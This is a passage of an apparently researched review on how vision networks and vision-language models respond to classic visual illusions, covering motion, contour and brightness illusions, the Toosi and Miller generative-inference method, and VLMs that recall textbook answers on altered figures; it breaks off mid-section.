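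Another test used the abutting grating, a figure made of two sets of parallel lines, with one set shifted so that its lines end at the gaps in the other. People see a clear edge where the two sets meet. Earlier researchers had used this effect to redraw handwritten digits so that only the line endings mark each digit's outline. Networks train on normal digits and then have to read the redrawn ones. Of 109 convolutional and transformer models, the vast majority performed close to random guessing.

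Zhang and colleagues built a network with four stages modelled on successive areas of the visual cortex, with feedback from each stage to the one before. It read the redrawn digits considerably more accurately than leading models did. Feedback does not fully explain this result, because the network also analysed the picture at several scales from the start and was trained to reproduce the outlines found by a separate edge detector. The researchers found in their tests that the analysis at several scales was essential. Digit accuracy also does not show how the network identified the digits. It could have used the line endings to identify a 6 without representing a continuous edge between them.

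### Still pictures that seem to move

The best-known claim about motion illusions concerns PredNet, a network that learns by predicting the next frame of a video. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained it on about five hours of video from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. They then tested it on the Rotating Snakes figure as follows:

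1. Give the network the same still picture 20 times, as if it were a video.
2. Let the network predict the next frame, treat that prediction as real, and predict another.
3. Use a standard program to measure how far each part of the picture has moved between the predicted frames.

The predicted frames rotated slightly in the direction people see. When the picture contained four rings, each turned in its expected direction, some clockwise and others counterclockwise. Control pictures with the same shapes and colours in a different order, which look still to people, produced almost no rotation. The network needed about 400,000 frames of training to show the illusion but about 40,000 to predict the motion of a real propeller. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images using predictive deep neural networks* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022) later found that networks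 of this kind clearly separated motion illusions from ordinary photographs and paintings in a set of 1,500 images.

The original training video had a fault that made the same frame appear twice in a row, according to *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*, the public record for the trained models. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) tested a corrected model in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*. The model still reproduced the coloured snakes illusion and a related colour-gradient illusion that Watanabe and colleagues had not tried, but it predicted no rotation for a greyscale version of the snakes, which works well on people.

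Kirubeswaran and Storrs then trained ten new copies on the same videos, each from a different random starting point, and only some reproduced the Rotating Snakes illusion. They trained ten more on greyscale video, but no network of either kind predicted rotation for the greyscale snakes. The 2018 result can therefore be reproduced, but it came from one trained copy, and other copies with the same design and training data often don't show the illusion.

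Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten other models, most of them built to estimate motion from video. People see the snakes turn mainly after small eye movements or blinks, so the researchers imitated these conditions. Some sequences held the picture still, some began with a blank screen, and others shifted the picture diagonally by 15 to 120 pixels, roughly the range from tiny to ordinary eye movements. They compared the motion each model reported, P, with the motion of a disc that really rotates, R:

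```
score  =  (sum of P · R over all locations)  /  (length of P × length of R)
```

A score of 1 means the directions match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Nine of the ten models detected real rotation. With the illusion, most scored close to 0 however the picture was presented.

The exception was Dual, a model based loosely on the motion pathways of the primate brain. With small simulated eye movements, its output showed partly counterclockwise motion for the greyscale and blue–yellow snakes and almost none for the control pictures. For the red–green version, the motion was often clockwise, although people see all three versions turn counterclockwise. Even at its best, the motion in Dual's output was patchy, whereas people see a smoothly turning disc.

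The score may understate weak illusions, though. The simulated eye movement shifts the whole picture, and most models mainly output that shift. Suppose a model correctly outputs a rotation of strength 1, plus a uniform shift of strength 3. The shift doesn't change the formula's numerator, but it makes P longer, so the score is only 1/√(1 + 9) ≈ 0.32. People see the rotation without the shift, after the eye has stopped. Subtracting the average motion before computing the score would be a simple way to check for this effect.

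Dual has one channel for changes in brightness and another for more complex features, and it merges them over six rounds of processing. The illusion was absent when the researchers decoded motion from the brightness channel alone. It appeared after the channels merged and was strongest after the sixth round.

Other motion illusions gave mixed results. In the Ouchi figure, a central patch seems to slide against its surroundings. Both Dual and a related model with only a brightness channel separated the two regions. No model captured the slow rotation people see in central drift illusions.

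### An object that seems to change position

After someone watches a pattern drift to the right for a while, a stationary object appears slightly too far to the left. This motion aftereffect is useful for testing networks because the object's perceived position shifts while its image stays the same. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect in people, macaque IT cortex and seven networks. *Current Biology* has since published the study (Neuroscience News, *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision*, 2026).

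Twenty-two people watched stripes drift left or right for 30 seconds, then for another 3 seconds between trials. In each trial, they saw an object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. For the monkeys, the researchers trained a decoder to estimate the object's position from IT activity recorded before the animals had watched any stripes. They then applied the decoder unchanged to activity recorded after 3 seconds of drifting stripes.

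The table gives the average horizontal shifts over 40 pictures, in degrees of visual angle. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and negative numbers mean a shift to the left.

| | After rightward motion | After leftward motion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.20 | +0.13 | 0.33 |
| Decoder for monkey IT | −0.71 | +0.14 | 0.84 |
| SlowFast, a video network | | | 0.019 |
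| ConvRNN, a video network with feedback | | | −0.002 |
| Five image networks with fading responses | | | −0.0002 to 0.0018 |

People judged the object's position as shifted opposite to the stripes' motion, whether the stripes moved left or right. Neither people nor monkeys showed a reliable vertical shift. In monkeys, the shift after leftward motion was not statistically significant, so the evidence from IT comes mainly from rightward motion. The monkeys also did not report where they saw the object, so the link to perception depends on comparing their neural activity with people's answers.

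An ordinary image network cannot pass this test, because it has no memory of earlier pictures and always responds to the same picture in the same way. The researchers therefore made the responses of five such networks fade while the stripes drifted, at rates they had measured in IT neurons. The fading disturbed the networks' position estimates about as much as adaptation disturbed those from IT, but did not consistently shift them opposite to the motion. Weaker responses alone evidently do not produce the illusion.

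The video networks are a fairer test because they process sequences. ConvRNN showed no human-like shift. SlowFast's shift was about a seventeenth of the human one but probably not zero, since the margin of error over 40 pictures is only about 0.008 degrees. *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models*, an earlier conference abstract from the same laboratory, reported a bias in both SlowFast and IT, but the full paper supports at most a very weak bias in SlowFast.

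Yakubovskaya and colleagues also calculated how adaptation changes the pattern of activity in monkey IT and imposed the same change on the image networks' features. The decoders' position estimates then shifted as people's do. The networks' features can therefore express the illusion in a form the decoders can read, so the decoders don't explain why it was missing before. Because the change came from the monkeys, the test doesn't show that the networks could produce the shift themselves.

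Neuroscience News describes current AI vision as tied to static pixel coordinates, but seven networks are too few to support such a broad conclusion. A later abstract from the same laboratory, Chuaqui, Dunnhofer and Kar's *IT Duration Coding Reflects Stimulus History, and Video ANNs Qualitatively Approximate This Computation* (2026), reports that earlier input affects how IT represents duration and that video networks roughly match this effect. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, found that networks trained to predict how a scene will develop matched IT better than other video networks, but none reproduced the shift in IT responses over time from an object's appearance towards its motion. These predictive networks would be good candidates for the aftereffect test.

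### Illusions that models designed for people

Researchers who test a network on famous illusions already know what people see, so they can keep trying read-outs until one matches. A stricter test is to use the model to design new pictures and then show them to people, because the model's prediction comes before anyone knows the human response.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues did this in their 2022 study. An image generator produced textured backgrounds, and the researchers placed two identical grey squares on each. A vision model measured how different the squares should look, and the generator learned to increase that difference. The researchers made 50 pictures with ODOG as the vision model and 50 with RestoreNet, a small restoration network. Ten people then chose the lighter square in each picture or reported no difference:

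| Vision model | Saw the predicted illusion | Saw no difference | Saw the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODOG | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| RestoreNet | 68% | 24% | 8% |

People saw the predicted illusion far more often than its reverse, so both models made useful predictions. RestoreNet, which learned from photographs and was not adjusted to fit human vision, did almost as well as a model built to fit it. However, the pictures were not very original. Unless the researchers carefully balanced the process that made them, it tended to put one square on a dark region and the other on a light one, which is ordinary simultaneous contrast.

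*The Art of Deception* used a diffusion model to put similar effects into more realistic scenes. Fifteen people saw 40 controls and 40 pictures designed to make two identical patches look different. They judged the patches to be different in 64% of the designed pictures and 13% of the controls. The controls are a strength because they show how often people report a difference without the intended illusion. But people answered only "identical" or "different", so the experiment did not test whether the patches looked different in the direction the model had predicted.

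PredNet has also helped to design illusions. *Fooling You, Fooling Me*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Lana Sinapayen and Eiji Watanabe paired it with a program that generates patterns. PredNet predicted how much each pattern would seem to move, and the program used these predictions to improve its next patterns. The researchers showed the final pictures to a few people, who saw motion in many but not all of them. Some of the pictures closely resembled illusions discovered decades earlier.

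The greyscale pictures generally worked better than the coloured ones. This is surprising because none of Kirubeswaran and Storrs' networks predicted motion in the greyscale snakes. Both results could be true if PredNet responds to some greyscale patterns but not that one. In the same article, Alexandra Gomez-Villa points out that models mostly produce new examples of known illusions and that discovering a new kind is much harder.

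### Natural images or built-in structure

One of the two main explanations for why networks and people share some illusions is that both have adapted to the same visual world. Gomez-Villa and colleagues describe illusions as pictures with unusual statistics, which a system tuned to ordinary scenes misinterprets. On this account, almost any network that learns enough from photographs should make similar errors.

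The other explanation is that the illusions follow from the way a system processes signals, whatever it has learned. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, support this with a model that has no free parameters. It adds up the signals of many simple motion detectors, each with a limit on how strongly it can respond. For example, signals of 3, 3 and −6 from three neighbouring detectors would cancel out, but if no signal can exceed 4 in either direction, the −6 becomes −4 and a net motion of 2 remains. The model also predicts that certain grey values will reverse the illusion, as they do for people.

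The evidence from trained networks favours the view that illusions depend on both a network's structure and its training data. The network with predictive feedback needed both the feedback and training on photographs to respond to the Kanizsa square. Rosario and colleagues trained two other motion models on Dual's data, and both matched people much less well, so the data alone are not enough. Removing either of Dual's channels weakened the illusion, as did changing its training data. The illusion nearly disappeared without scenes showing untextured objects and objects with non-matte surfaces. All of these altered versions still measured real rotation accurately. However, copies of PredNet with the same structure and training data varied in whether they showed the illusion, so even the two together did not guarantee it.

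The two explanations also overlap in people, because human motion detectors may have evolved their structure to suit natural scenes. The effects of learning and structure are easier to separate in a trained network than in biology.

Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, provides some of the broadest evidence for the role of natural images. The study tested 25 image and video generators on the Thatcher illusion, in which turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. Fukiage added noise to each picture and measured each generator's error in predicting that noise. A larger error suggests that the picture is less typical of the generator's training images.

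The errors for single pictures were a poor guide to what looks natural, because they depend heavily on how complex a picture is. Removing a shadow, for example, can lower the error even though the scene becomes physically wrong. Fukiage therefore used the difference between two versions of the same picture:

```
unnaturalness of a change  =  error for the changed picture  −  error for the original picture
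```

Suppose altering a cluttered picture raises the error from 0.20 to 0.21, and altering a plain one raises it from 0.05 to 0.09. The cluttered picture has the higher error before and after, but the change to the plain one matters more because it raises the error by 0.04 rather than 0.01.

Measured this way, the generators responded more strongly to changes in upright faces than in inverted ones, as people do. Across 280 pairs of face pictures, the best generator's differences correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of how unnatural each change looked. For 288 pairs of scenes with altered shadows, reflections or lighting, the best correlation was 0.64. Both figures are the highest among 25 models, so they do not describe a typical generator. The generators also responded less than people did to some changes, such as small colour mismatches in reflections.

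The generators come from 11 families with different designs, so their shared training on photographs is a plausible reason for the common pattern. Most faces in photographs are upright, which gives a generator more examples of how upright faces should look. But Fukiage used pretrained models and did not vary the training pictures. A more direct test would train the same generator on upside-down photographs. If the statistics of the pictures are responsible, it should respond most strongly to altered faces that are upside down.

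## Illusions produced by following a robust model's gradients

Tahereh Toosi and Kenneth Miller, neuroscientists at Columbia University, have tested robust classifiers on classical illusions more directly than anyone else. In their method, called generative inference, they feed an illusion figure to a robust ResNet-50 and change the figure in small steps along the network's gradient. With a Kanizsa square, edges gradually form in the blank space where people see a white square. The published evidence does not yet show that robust training is necessary for this effect, or that the method can predict an illusion its users don't already know.

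### How the procedure works

During training, an error signal travels backwards through a classifier's connections, and the training program uses it to adjust the weights. Toosi and Miller (2024), in *Generative perceptual inference in deep neural network models of object recognition*, keep the weights fixed and use the backward signal to change the activity in the network's early layers:

```
new activity  =  current activity  +  α × (rescaled error signal)
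```

The number α sets the size of each step, and the steps continue until the activity settles. In Toosi's public demonstrations, the program changes the picture itself. It divides the gradient by its length so that every step is the same size, and it can add a little random noise at each step.

This is close to an adversarial attack, except that nobody chooses a class to aim for. Toosi has used two objectives instead. One, called "increase confidence", moves away from the class that the network rated least likely at the start. In a thread announcing a later preprint, Toosi (2025) reports that this class was "trolleybus" for the Kanizsa square. It sounds like an odd way to find a square, but the softmax formula shows what such a step does:

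```
gradient of −ln p(trolleybus | x)
    =  (sum over classes c of  p(c | x) × gradient of z_c)  −  gradient of z_trolleybus
```

The sum strengthens each class in proportion to the probability it already has. When the network is unsure, the sum is spread over many classes, and much of the step only weakens the features that favour "trolleybus". Once one class is more probable than the rest, the sum mostly strengthens that class's features.

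The other objective is Prior-Guided Drift Diffusion, which Toosi and Miller also use in their workshop paper *Unifying Gestalt Principles Through Inference-Time Prior Integration* (2025). It compares the network's response to the current picture with its response to a noisy copy of the figure, and increases the difference:

```
raise   | response(current picture) − response(figure + noise) |²
```

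The researcher can measure the response at any layer. Measuring at an early layer doesn't involve the object classes, so whatever appears must come from simpler features.

If the copy has no noise, the program uses the figure itself for comparison. It then pushes the layer's response away from the original, mostly along the directions to which that layer is most sensitive, much as an untargeted attack would. In robust models, those directions tend to look like parts of objects, so parts of objects tend to appear in the image.

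### The claimed link to a generative model

An image generator needs a way to make a picture more typical of its class. The gradient of ln p(x | y) gives the direction of change, where p(x | y) is the probability of picture x given class y. Toosi and Miller (2024) state in *Illusions as features* that the error signals in a robust classifier approximate this gradient. If so, the classifier contains an implicit generator, and generative inference draws on the classifier's "prior", meaning what it has learned about how pictures usually look.

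A classifier supplies a slightly different quantity. By the form of Bayes' rule that Ganz and colleagues used,

```
gradient of ln p(y | x)  =  gradient of ln p(x | y)  −  gradient of ln p(x)
```

The left side comes from the classifier. It matches the generator's gradient only where the last term is small. Suppose a single number x describes each picture, and two equally common classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 and +1. For the class centred on +1, the two gradients are:

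| x | Classifier's gradient | Generator's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.005 | −2 |

The generator's and classifier's gradients agree exactly halfway between the classes. At x = 3, which is unusual for either class, the generator's gradient points back towards typical examples, while the classifier's is very small and points further away from them.

Black discs on a blank background are also unlike the photographs the network was trained on, so the approximation may be poor for the images where Toosi and Miller need it. Robust training could help by removing sensitivity to unnatural changes, but it does not supply the missing term. Toosi and Miller state in their conference paper that the error signal can estimate the prior, but they leave those results out. The abstract of the October 2025 preprint, *Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning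 and perception*, makes the weaker claim that, under stated assumptions, the gradients approximate directions that are "informative about the data distribution". These are not necessarily the directions a generator would follow.

### What appears in each figure

The conference paper covers the Kanizsa square and Rubin's vase, the figure that people can see either as a vase or as two faces in profile. Toosi's thread adds several others:

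| Figure | What people see | What Toosi and Miller report | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanizsa square | A white square | Edge-like patterns around the blank area | By eye, and a general likeness to recordings from animals |
| Rubin's vase | A vase or two faces | Vase patterns or facial features, depending on the training pictures | By eye |
| Neon colour spreading | A tinted disc where there are only coloured lines | The disc appears | By eye; recordings from mice exist |
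| Grouping by similarity or continuity | Separate elements that belong together | Changes that spread through the group | Likeness to a delay in monkey recordings |
| Cornsweet, Ehrenstein, checker shadow and confetti | False differences in brightness or colour | The method "accounts for all of them" | Known human illusions; no neural recordings |

For the Kanizsa square, the conference paper shows the network's early activity after 20 and 40 steps, but it includes no measurement of the edges and no control figure. An obvious control would be to turn all the discs outwards, since people then see no square. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) included this control when testing a network with predictive feedback, and also varied the brightness, size and position of the shapes. Without such a control, we can't tell whether the new edges are an illusory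 square or the gradient simply extends any straight edge it starts from.

The network's own labels are inconclusive. According to Toosi, the label changed from "plectrum" to "lampshade", with higher confidence. A lampshade has straight sides, as a square does, but people don't report seeing a lampshade in a Kanizsa square. Toosi may be right that the new label is the closest meaningful interpretation available to a network with no class for squares.

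A comparison between training sets is more persuasive. Toosi reports that three other architectures trained on ImageNet also produced the contours, whereas identical architectures trained on faces or places did not. The contours therefore don't come from the procedure or the architecture alone. This evidence is weaker if the networks didn't have an equal chance to produce the contours, since settings that suit a network trained on objects may not suit one trained on faces.

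What a network produces from Rubin's vase also depends on its training. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet produced vase-like patterns, and one trained to recognise faces produced facial features. But ImageNet has a class for vases and none for human faces, so the list of classes largely determines the result. It would help to know whether the face network also produces facial features from figures in which people see no faces. Two separate networks also do not reproduce the way a person switches between seeing the vase and seeing the faces with a single visual system. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) comes closer by showing that image generators could reconstruct an ambiguous figure as either of the two animals people see in it.

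The brightness illusions would be the easiest to measure. In the Cornsweet illusion, two areas of the same grey look different because of a narrow band of shading where they meet. A researcher could plot the grey values across the finished picture, away from that band, and check which side came out lighter and by how much. Toosi instead asks visitors to the demonstration to cover the middle line with a finger and look at the result. The researcher could also use the measurements to compare other explanations. *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images* (Saha, Konkle and Alvarez) attributes lightness illusions to a system that rebuilds pictures from their edges, with no classifier involved.

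### Comparison with the brain

Toosi and Miller want to explain why neurons in early visual areas respond to contours that are not in the picture. In animal experiments, these responses arrive late, in the layers of cortex that receive feedback, and disappear when experimenters disrupt that feedback. According to the preprint's abstract, the model reproduces both findings.

Both findings follow largely from the way the procedure works. The first pass through the network changes nothing in the picture or the activity, so any new edge must appear later. Switching off the backward signal removes every update, so no edge can form. Many other iterative procedures would pass the same test. A harder test would compare the whole time course, for example whether figures that need more steps in the model also take longer to affect real neurons.

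Toosi reports that two networks with feedback connections, CORnet-S and a predictive-coding network, did not develop the late responses when trained on ImageNet. Feedback connections alone are evidently not enough to produce these responses, at least with that training.

The biology is also less settled than Toosi's account suggests. Toosi attributes the responses to feedback from higher areas rather than to local loops. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, which recorded such responses in the primary visual cortex of mice, emphasises recurrent activity that completes a partial pattern. The two mechanisms could work together. Grouping by continuity may not require feedback. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) found that a network with only forward connections could link separate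 line segments into a curve much as people do. However, they had to fine-tune it to detect contours, and its sensitivity was most human-like after training on gentle curves.

### Is robust training necessary?

Showing that robust training matters requires running the same procedure on an ordinary model. The conference paper does not include this comparison. Toosi lists other architectures without saying which were robust, and the preprint's abstract attributes the results to networks "tuned solely for recognition". One version of the public demonstration lets visitors switch to an ordinary ResNet-50 but gives no results for it.

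The most likely outcome is static, because following an ordinary model's gradient usually produces it. That would only show that the procedure cannot display an illusion in an ordinary model. Fort and Whitaker produced recognisable volcanoes from ordinary CLIP models by changing the search, and a similar change may work for illusory contours.

In *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, Kobayashi and Nishida (2026) looked for a picture that produces the same internal response in a network as an illusion figure, while constraining the pixels around the discs or other shapes that induce the illusion. Illusory shapes appeared in pictures matched to the early layers of several convolutional networks trained to recognise objects. The abstract does not mention robust training. Untrained networks and control pictures produced no such shapes. Networks trained to predict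 activity in the human early visual cortex produced blurry but discernible surfaces.

Early layers may be a good place to look, because Feather and colleagues found that pictures matched to the early stages of ordinary networks still resemble the original photograph. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) reports a Kanizsa effect in another kind of network, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs. The effect appeared only when the notched discs lined up.

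Both studies had a control that the 2024 conference paper lacks, and neither describes its networks as robust. Learning from natural images therefore seems more important than robust training for whether a network has an illusory contour. Robust training probably matters for making the contour visible by following the gradient alone. A direct test would run a robust and a non-robust ResNet-50 on inward-facing and outward-facing discs and measure the contrast along the four missing sides. If robustness matters, the difference between the two arrangements should be larger in the robust model.

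### Prediction or fitting

Toosi's *Generative Inference Demo* invites visitors to pick an illusion and load "the optimal parameters for that illusion". A later version, *Human Hallucination Prediction*, offers the same figures along with ordinary photographs. Its robust ResNet-50 has an L2 training budget of 3, the same as the model that worked best in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments on people. The main settings for the illusion figures are:

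| Figure | Layer | Noise in the comparison copy | Steps | Step size | Limit on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanizsa square | Whole network | 0 | 100 | 0.64 | 5 |
| Rubin's vase | Final pooling | 0.9 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Neon colour spreading | Third block | 0.8 | 101 | 1 | 20 |
| Cornsweet | Third block | 0.5 | 51 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Ehrenstein | Third block | 0.5 | 101 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Confetti | Third block | 0.1 | 101 | 0.5 | 20 |
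| Grouping by continuity | Third block | 0 | 101 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Figure and ground | Third block | 0.1 | 101 | 0.5 | 3 |

The settings are not completely arbitrary. Six of the eight figures use the same layer, and confetti and figure-ground differ only in the limit on change. That limit applies to the length of the change in each pixel's colour, which can never exceed √3 ≈ 1.73, so it has an effect only for Rubin's vase, where it is 0.81. For the other seven figures, the step size and the number of steps decide how much the picture changes. The steps for the Kanizsa square could add up to an L2 distance of 64 if they all pointed the same way, not counting the added noise. Gaziv and colleagues needed a distance of only 30 to turn one animal into another.

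This freedom matters because Toosi knew what each figure should look like. If each combination of settings had a 10% chance of producing a convincing edge in the right place by luck, someone who tried 20 independent combinations would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that worked (1 − 0.9²⁰). The real chances are unknown, and the results with networks trained on faces and places suggest that luck doesn't fully explain the matches. But a match found by trying different settings is much weaker evidence than one from settings fixed beforehand.

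Toosi has since published a simplified version of the demonstration on Hugging Face, under the username ttoosi. It replaces the illusion figures with photographs of an art gallery, a farm and a city office. The noise levels are now the same for every picture, but the step size, layer and region of emphasis still vary. For the office, the steps are 250 times as large at a chosen point as at the edges, so the user largely decides where a "predicted hallucination" will form. The user can also choose its category.

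The demonstration includes no human data to support its claim that the result "matches what humans hallucinate in ambiguous images". As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of generative inference or a test of its predictions on people. Kobayashi and Nishida's study supports the broader idea that recognition networks represent illusory contours, but it used a different method.

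*Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (Sinapayen and Watanabe, 2021) and work by Gomez-Villa and colleagues have already tested other models by showing people newly designed illusions. To test generative inference, a researcher could fix its settings, generate hundreds of new arrangements of discs and lines, and sort them by whether the model produces a contour. People who knew nothing about the sorting would then trace any edges they saw. The figures where the model produces no contour matter as much as those where it does, because a method that draws contours everywhere would also find all the real illusions.

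Generative inference can produce structure that people don't normally see. Both of Toosi's objectives turned pure noise into patterns that Toosi calls meaningful, but the patterns differed, so what the network supposedly expects to see depends partly on the objective. Toosi and Miller's project page, *Generative Inference*, treats this as a strength. It places the effects on a scale from pure sensory evidence to pure prior knowledge, with clear objects at one end, illusions in between, and imagination and hallucination at the other.

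Toosi and Miller (2025) extend this idea in *A unified computational framework for visual dysfunctions in psychosis*. They report that changing a single parameter, which controls how strongly the prior affects perception, moves the model from normal vision to hallucinations like those in psychosis. Along the way, the model reproduces changes in contrast sensitivity and difficulty recognising facial emotions. But if researchers can choose the parameter's value after seeing the symptoms, they can fit almost any degree of distortion. A stricter test would estimate the value from one person's contrast sensitivity, then use it to predict how well that person recognises facial emotions and how strongly they see a Kanizsa square.

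## What vision-language models say about illusions

Vision-language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini take in pictures and text and answer in words, so anyone can show them an illusion and ask which line is longer. They need separate treatment because, unlike networks without language, they have learned from a great deal of writing about famous illusions. If a model answers that the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal but have the same length, it may have compared the lines, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated the usual explanation.

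*Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of vision-language models. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of features, a connector converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. A human-like answer to an illusion could therefore come from the encoder or from the language model.

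### Figures that only resemble an illusion

To test whether a model is comparing what is in the image or recalling a known illusion, researchers draw a similar figure in which the apparent difference is real. For example, they keep the fins of the Müller-Lyer figure but make one line clearly longer. Anyone who compares the lines will call them unequal. A model that has only recognised the figure will wrongly answer that they are equal, because they are equal in the original illusion.

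Human-like answers to the original figures are hard to interpret without this control. According to Yang and colleagues, *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023) found that larger models agreed more with human perception. But larger models may also have memorised more about illusions.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) altered ten illusions in this way and tested eight models on them. One altered figure was an ordinary duck that resembled the famous duck-rabbit drawing. The three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of the altered figures as illusions. When Ullman added "In the following visual illusion" to the start of the question, they treated nearly all of the figures as illusions. They also reported illusions in some plain control images. Ullman was the sole rater of the open-ended answers and tested no human participants, so the study is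 better evidence that the error exists than of how common it is.

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, added human participants and fixed answer options. For each figure, they asked which circle (or line) is bigger and which appears bigger. In their altered figures, the one that the illusion makes look bigger really was bigger, so both questions had the same answer. For controls, they removed the inducers, the parts of a figure that cause the illusion.

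| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real illusions, both answers right | 75.0% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Altered illusions, both answers right | 14.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Altered illusions, only the appearance right | 81.0% | 94.1% | 0% |
| Altered illusions without inducers, both answers right | 52.4% | 11.8% | 100% |

In the last three rows, each model's results cover only the figures whose original versions it answered fully correctly (21 for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude). The human column shows the most common answer among 52 people, so it doesn't show individual mistakes.

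On the real illusions, GPT-4o seems to understand the figures better than people do. On the altered ones, it usually answered wrongly that one circle appears bigger but both are the same size, which is the textbook answer for the original. Claude made the same mistake, but it did almost as badly when there were no inducers and hardly anything to recognise. Claude may have tended to answer "the same" or been poor at comparing simple shapes, so the evidence that a model was recalling the textbook answer is stronger for GPT-4o.

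### Recall or weak vision

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on an equal mix of original and altered illusions and found that they performed at about chance. A model that always gives the textbook answer would also score 50% on such a mix, so average scores can hide this problem.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, therefore reported the two kinds of figure separately, for 15 models and 27 illusions. They asked whether the two targets were the same and, separately, whether they were different, and counted a figure only if both answers were right. These are the results for three of the models:

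| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original without inducers | Altered without inducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

All three models average about 48% on the illusions, but for different reasons. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 percentage points when the illusions were altered and by 44 when the same change was made without inducers. The first drop is about twice the second, which suggests that recognising the illusion made GPT-5 much worse. For Opus 4.1 the two drops were almost equal, so much of its trouble may have come from difficulty comparing the shapes, even without inducers.

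However, the controls are an imperfect measure of what a model can see. GPT-5's accuracy on the altered figures without inducers fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration got stronger, even though a larger difference should be easier to notice.

Sun and colleagues also showed models the fins of the Müller-Lyer figure without the lines. GPT-5 still answered that the two lines had equal length. It had to answer yes or no, so it could object to the missing lines only in its written reasoning, but its answer is consistent with recalling what is usually said about the illusion.

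Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and judge only what was visible raised its accuracy on altered versions of size illusions from 2% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 98% to 14%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model could compare the shapes once it stopped relying on memory.

GPT-5 may instead have responded to the illusions as people do. With the same instruction, it remained 100% accurate on the originals without inducers, and it stopped reliably calling equal targets equal only when the fins or surrounding circles were present, as a person who saw the illusion would. But GPT-5 was asked only whether the targets were the same or different, so we don't know whether it would have chosen the line that looks longer to people.

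*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) attributes this recall to the training data. Almost every picture online that looks like an illusion is one, so a model rarely sees a case where the textbook answer is wrong. In a 2026 competition on this problem, the top entry on the leaderboard in *Beyond Shortcuts* (2026) scored 81.4% on original figures and 61.9% on altered ones.

*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) reached 90.5% overall with Claude Opus 4.6 by editing each picture to weaken or remove the inducers, then taking the majority of five answers. The method is practical, but it works partly by removing the illusion.

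Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid famous figures by collecting 650 photographs of real-world illusions. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.4% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59.2%. The researchers found the photographs through search engines, so some may have been in the models' training data. The overall scores also don't show whether the models made the same mistakes as people, because a model that misread every scene the way people do would get many questions wrong too.

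### One picture, eight questions

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), Eiji Watanabe, who also led the original PredNet study, asked vision-language models different questions about the same images. Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 illusions. Some showed the usual illusion, some reversed the inducers (the elements that cause the illusion), and some had no inducers. For figures such as the Müller-Lyer lines, reversing the inducers should make the other line look longer.

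The neutral question was which line looks longer. Five versions each added a warning not to be fooled or a true statement: that the figure was an illusion, what kind it was, what it was called, or that the lines were equal. Another version added the false statement that the line expected to look shorter was slightly longer. Only one version was a question about which line is actually longer.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 460,800 one-word answers, with "thinking" (reasoning before the answer) either off or allowed:

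| | Haiku, off | Haiku, allowed | Sonnet, off | Sonnet, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers when told the truth and asked about appearance | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct answers on figures without inducers but with a real 10% difference | 77% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Illusions whose effect followed the picture after the truth was stated | 6 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

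Asking about the physical fact almost eliminated illusion answers. The warning reduced them, especially with thinking, but naming the illusion or stating the truth did not.

The second row exaggerates the effect, because asking "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to pick a line. Watanabe therefore looked only at answers that named a side:

```
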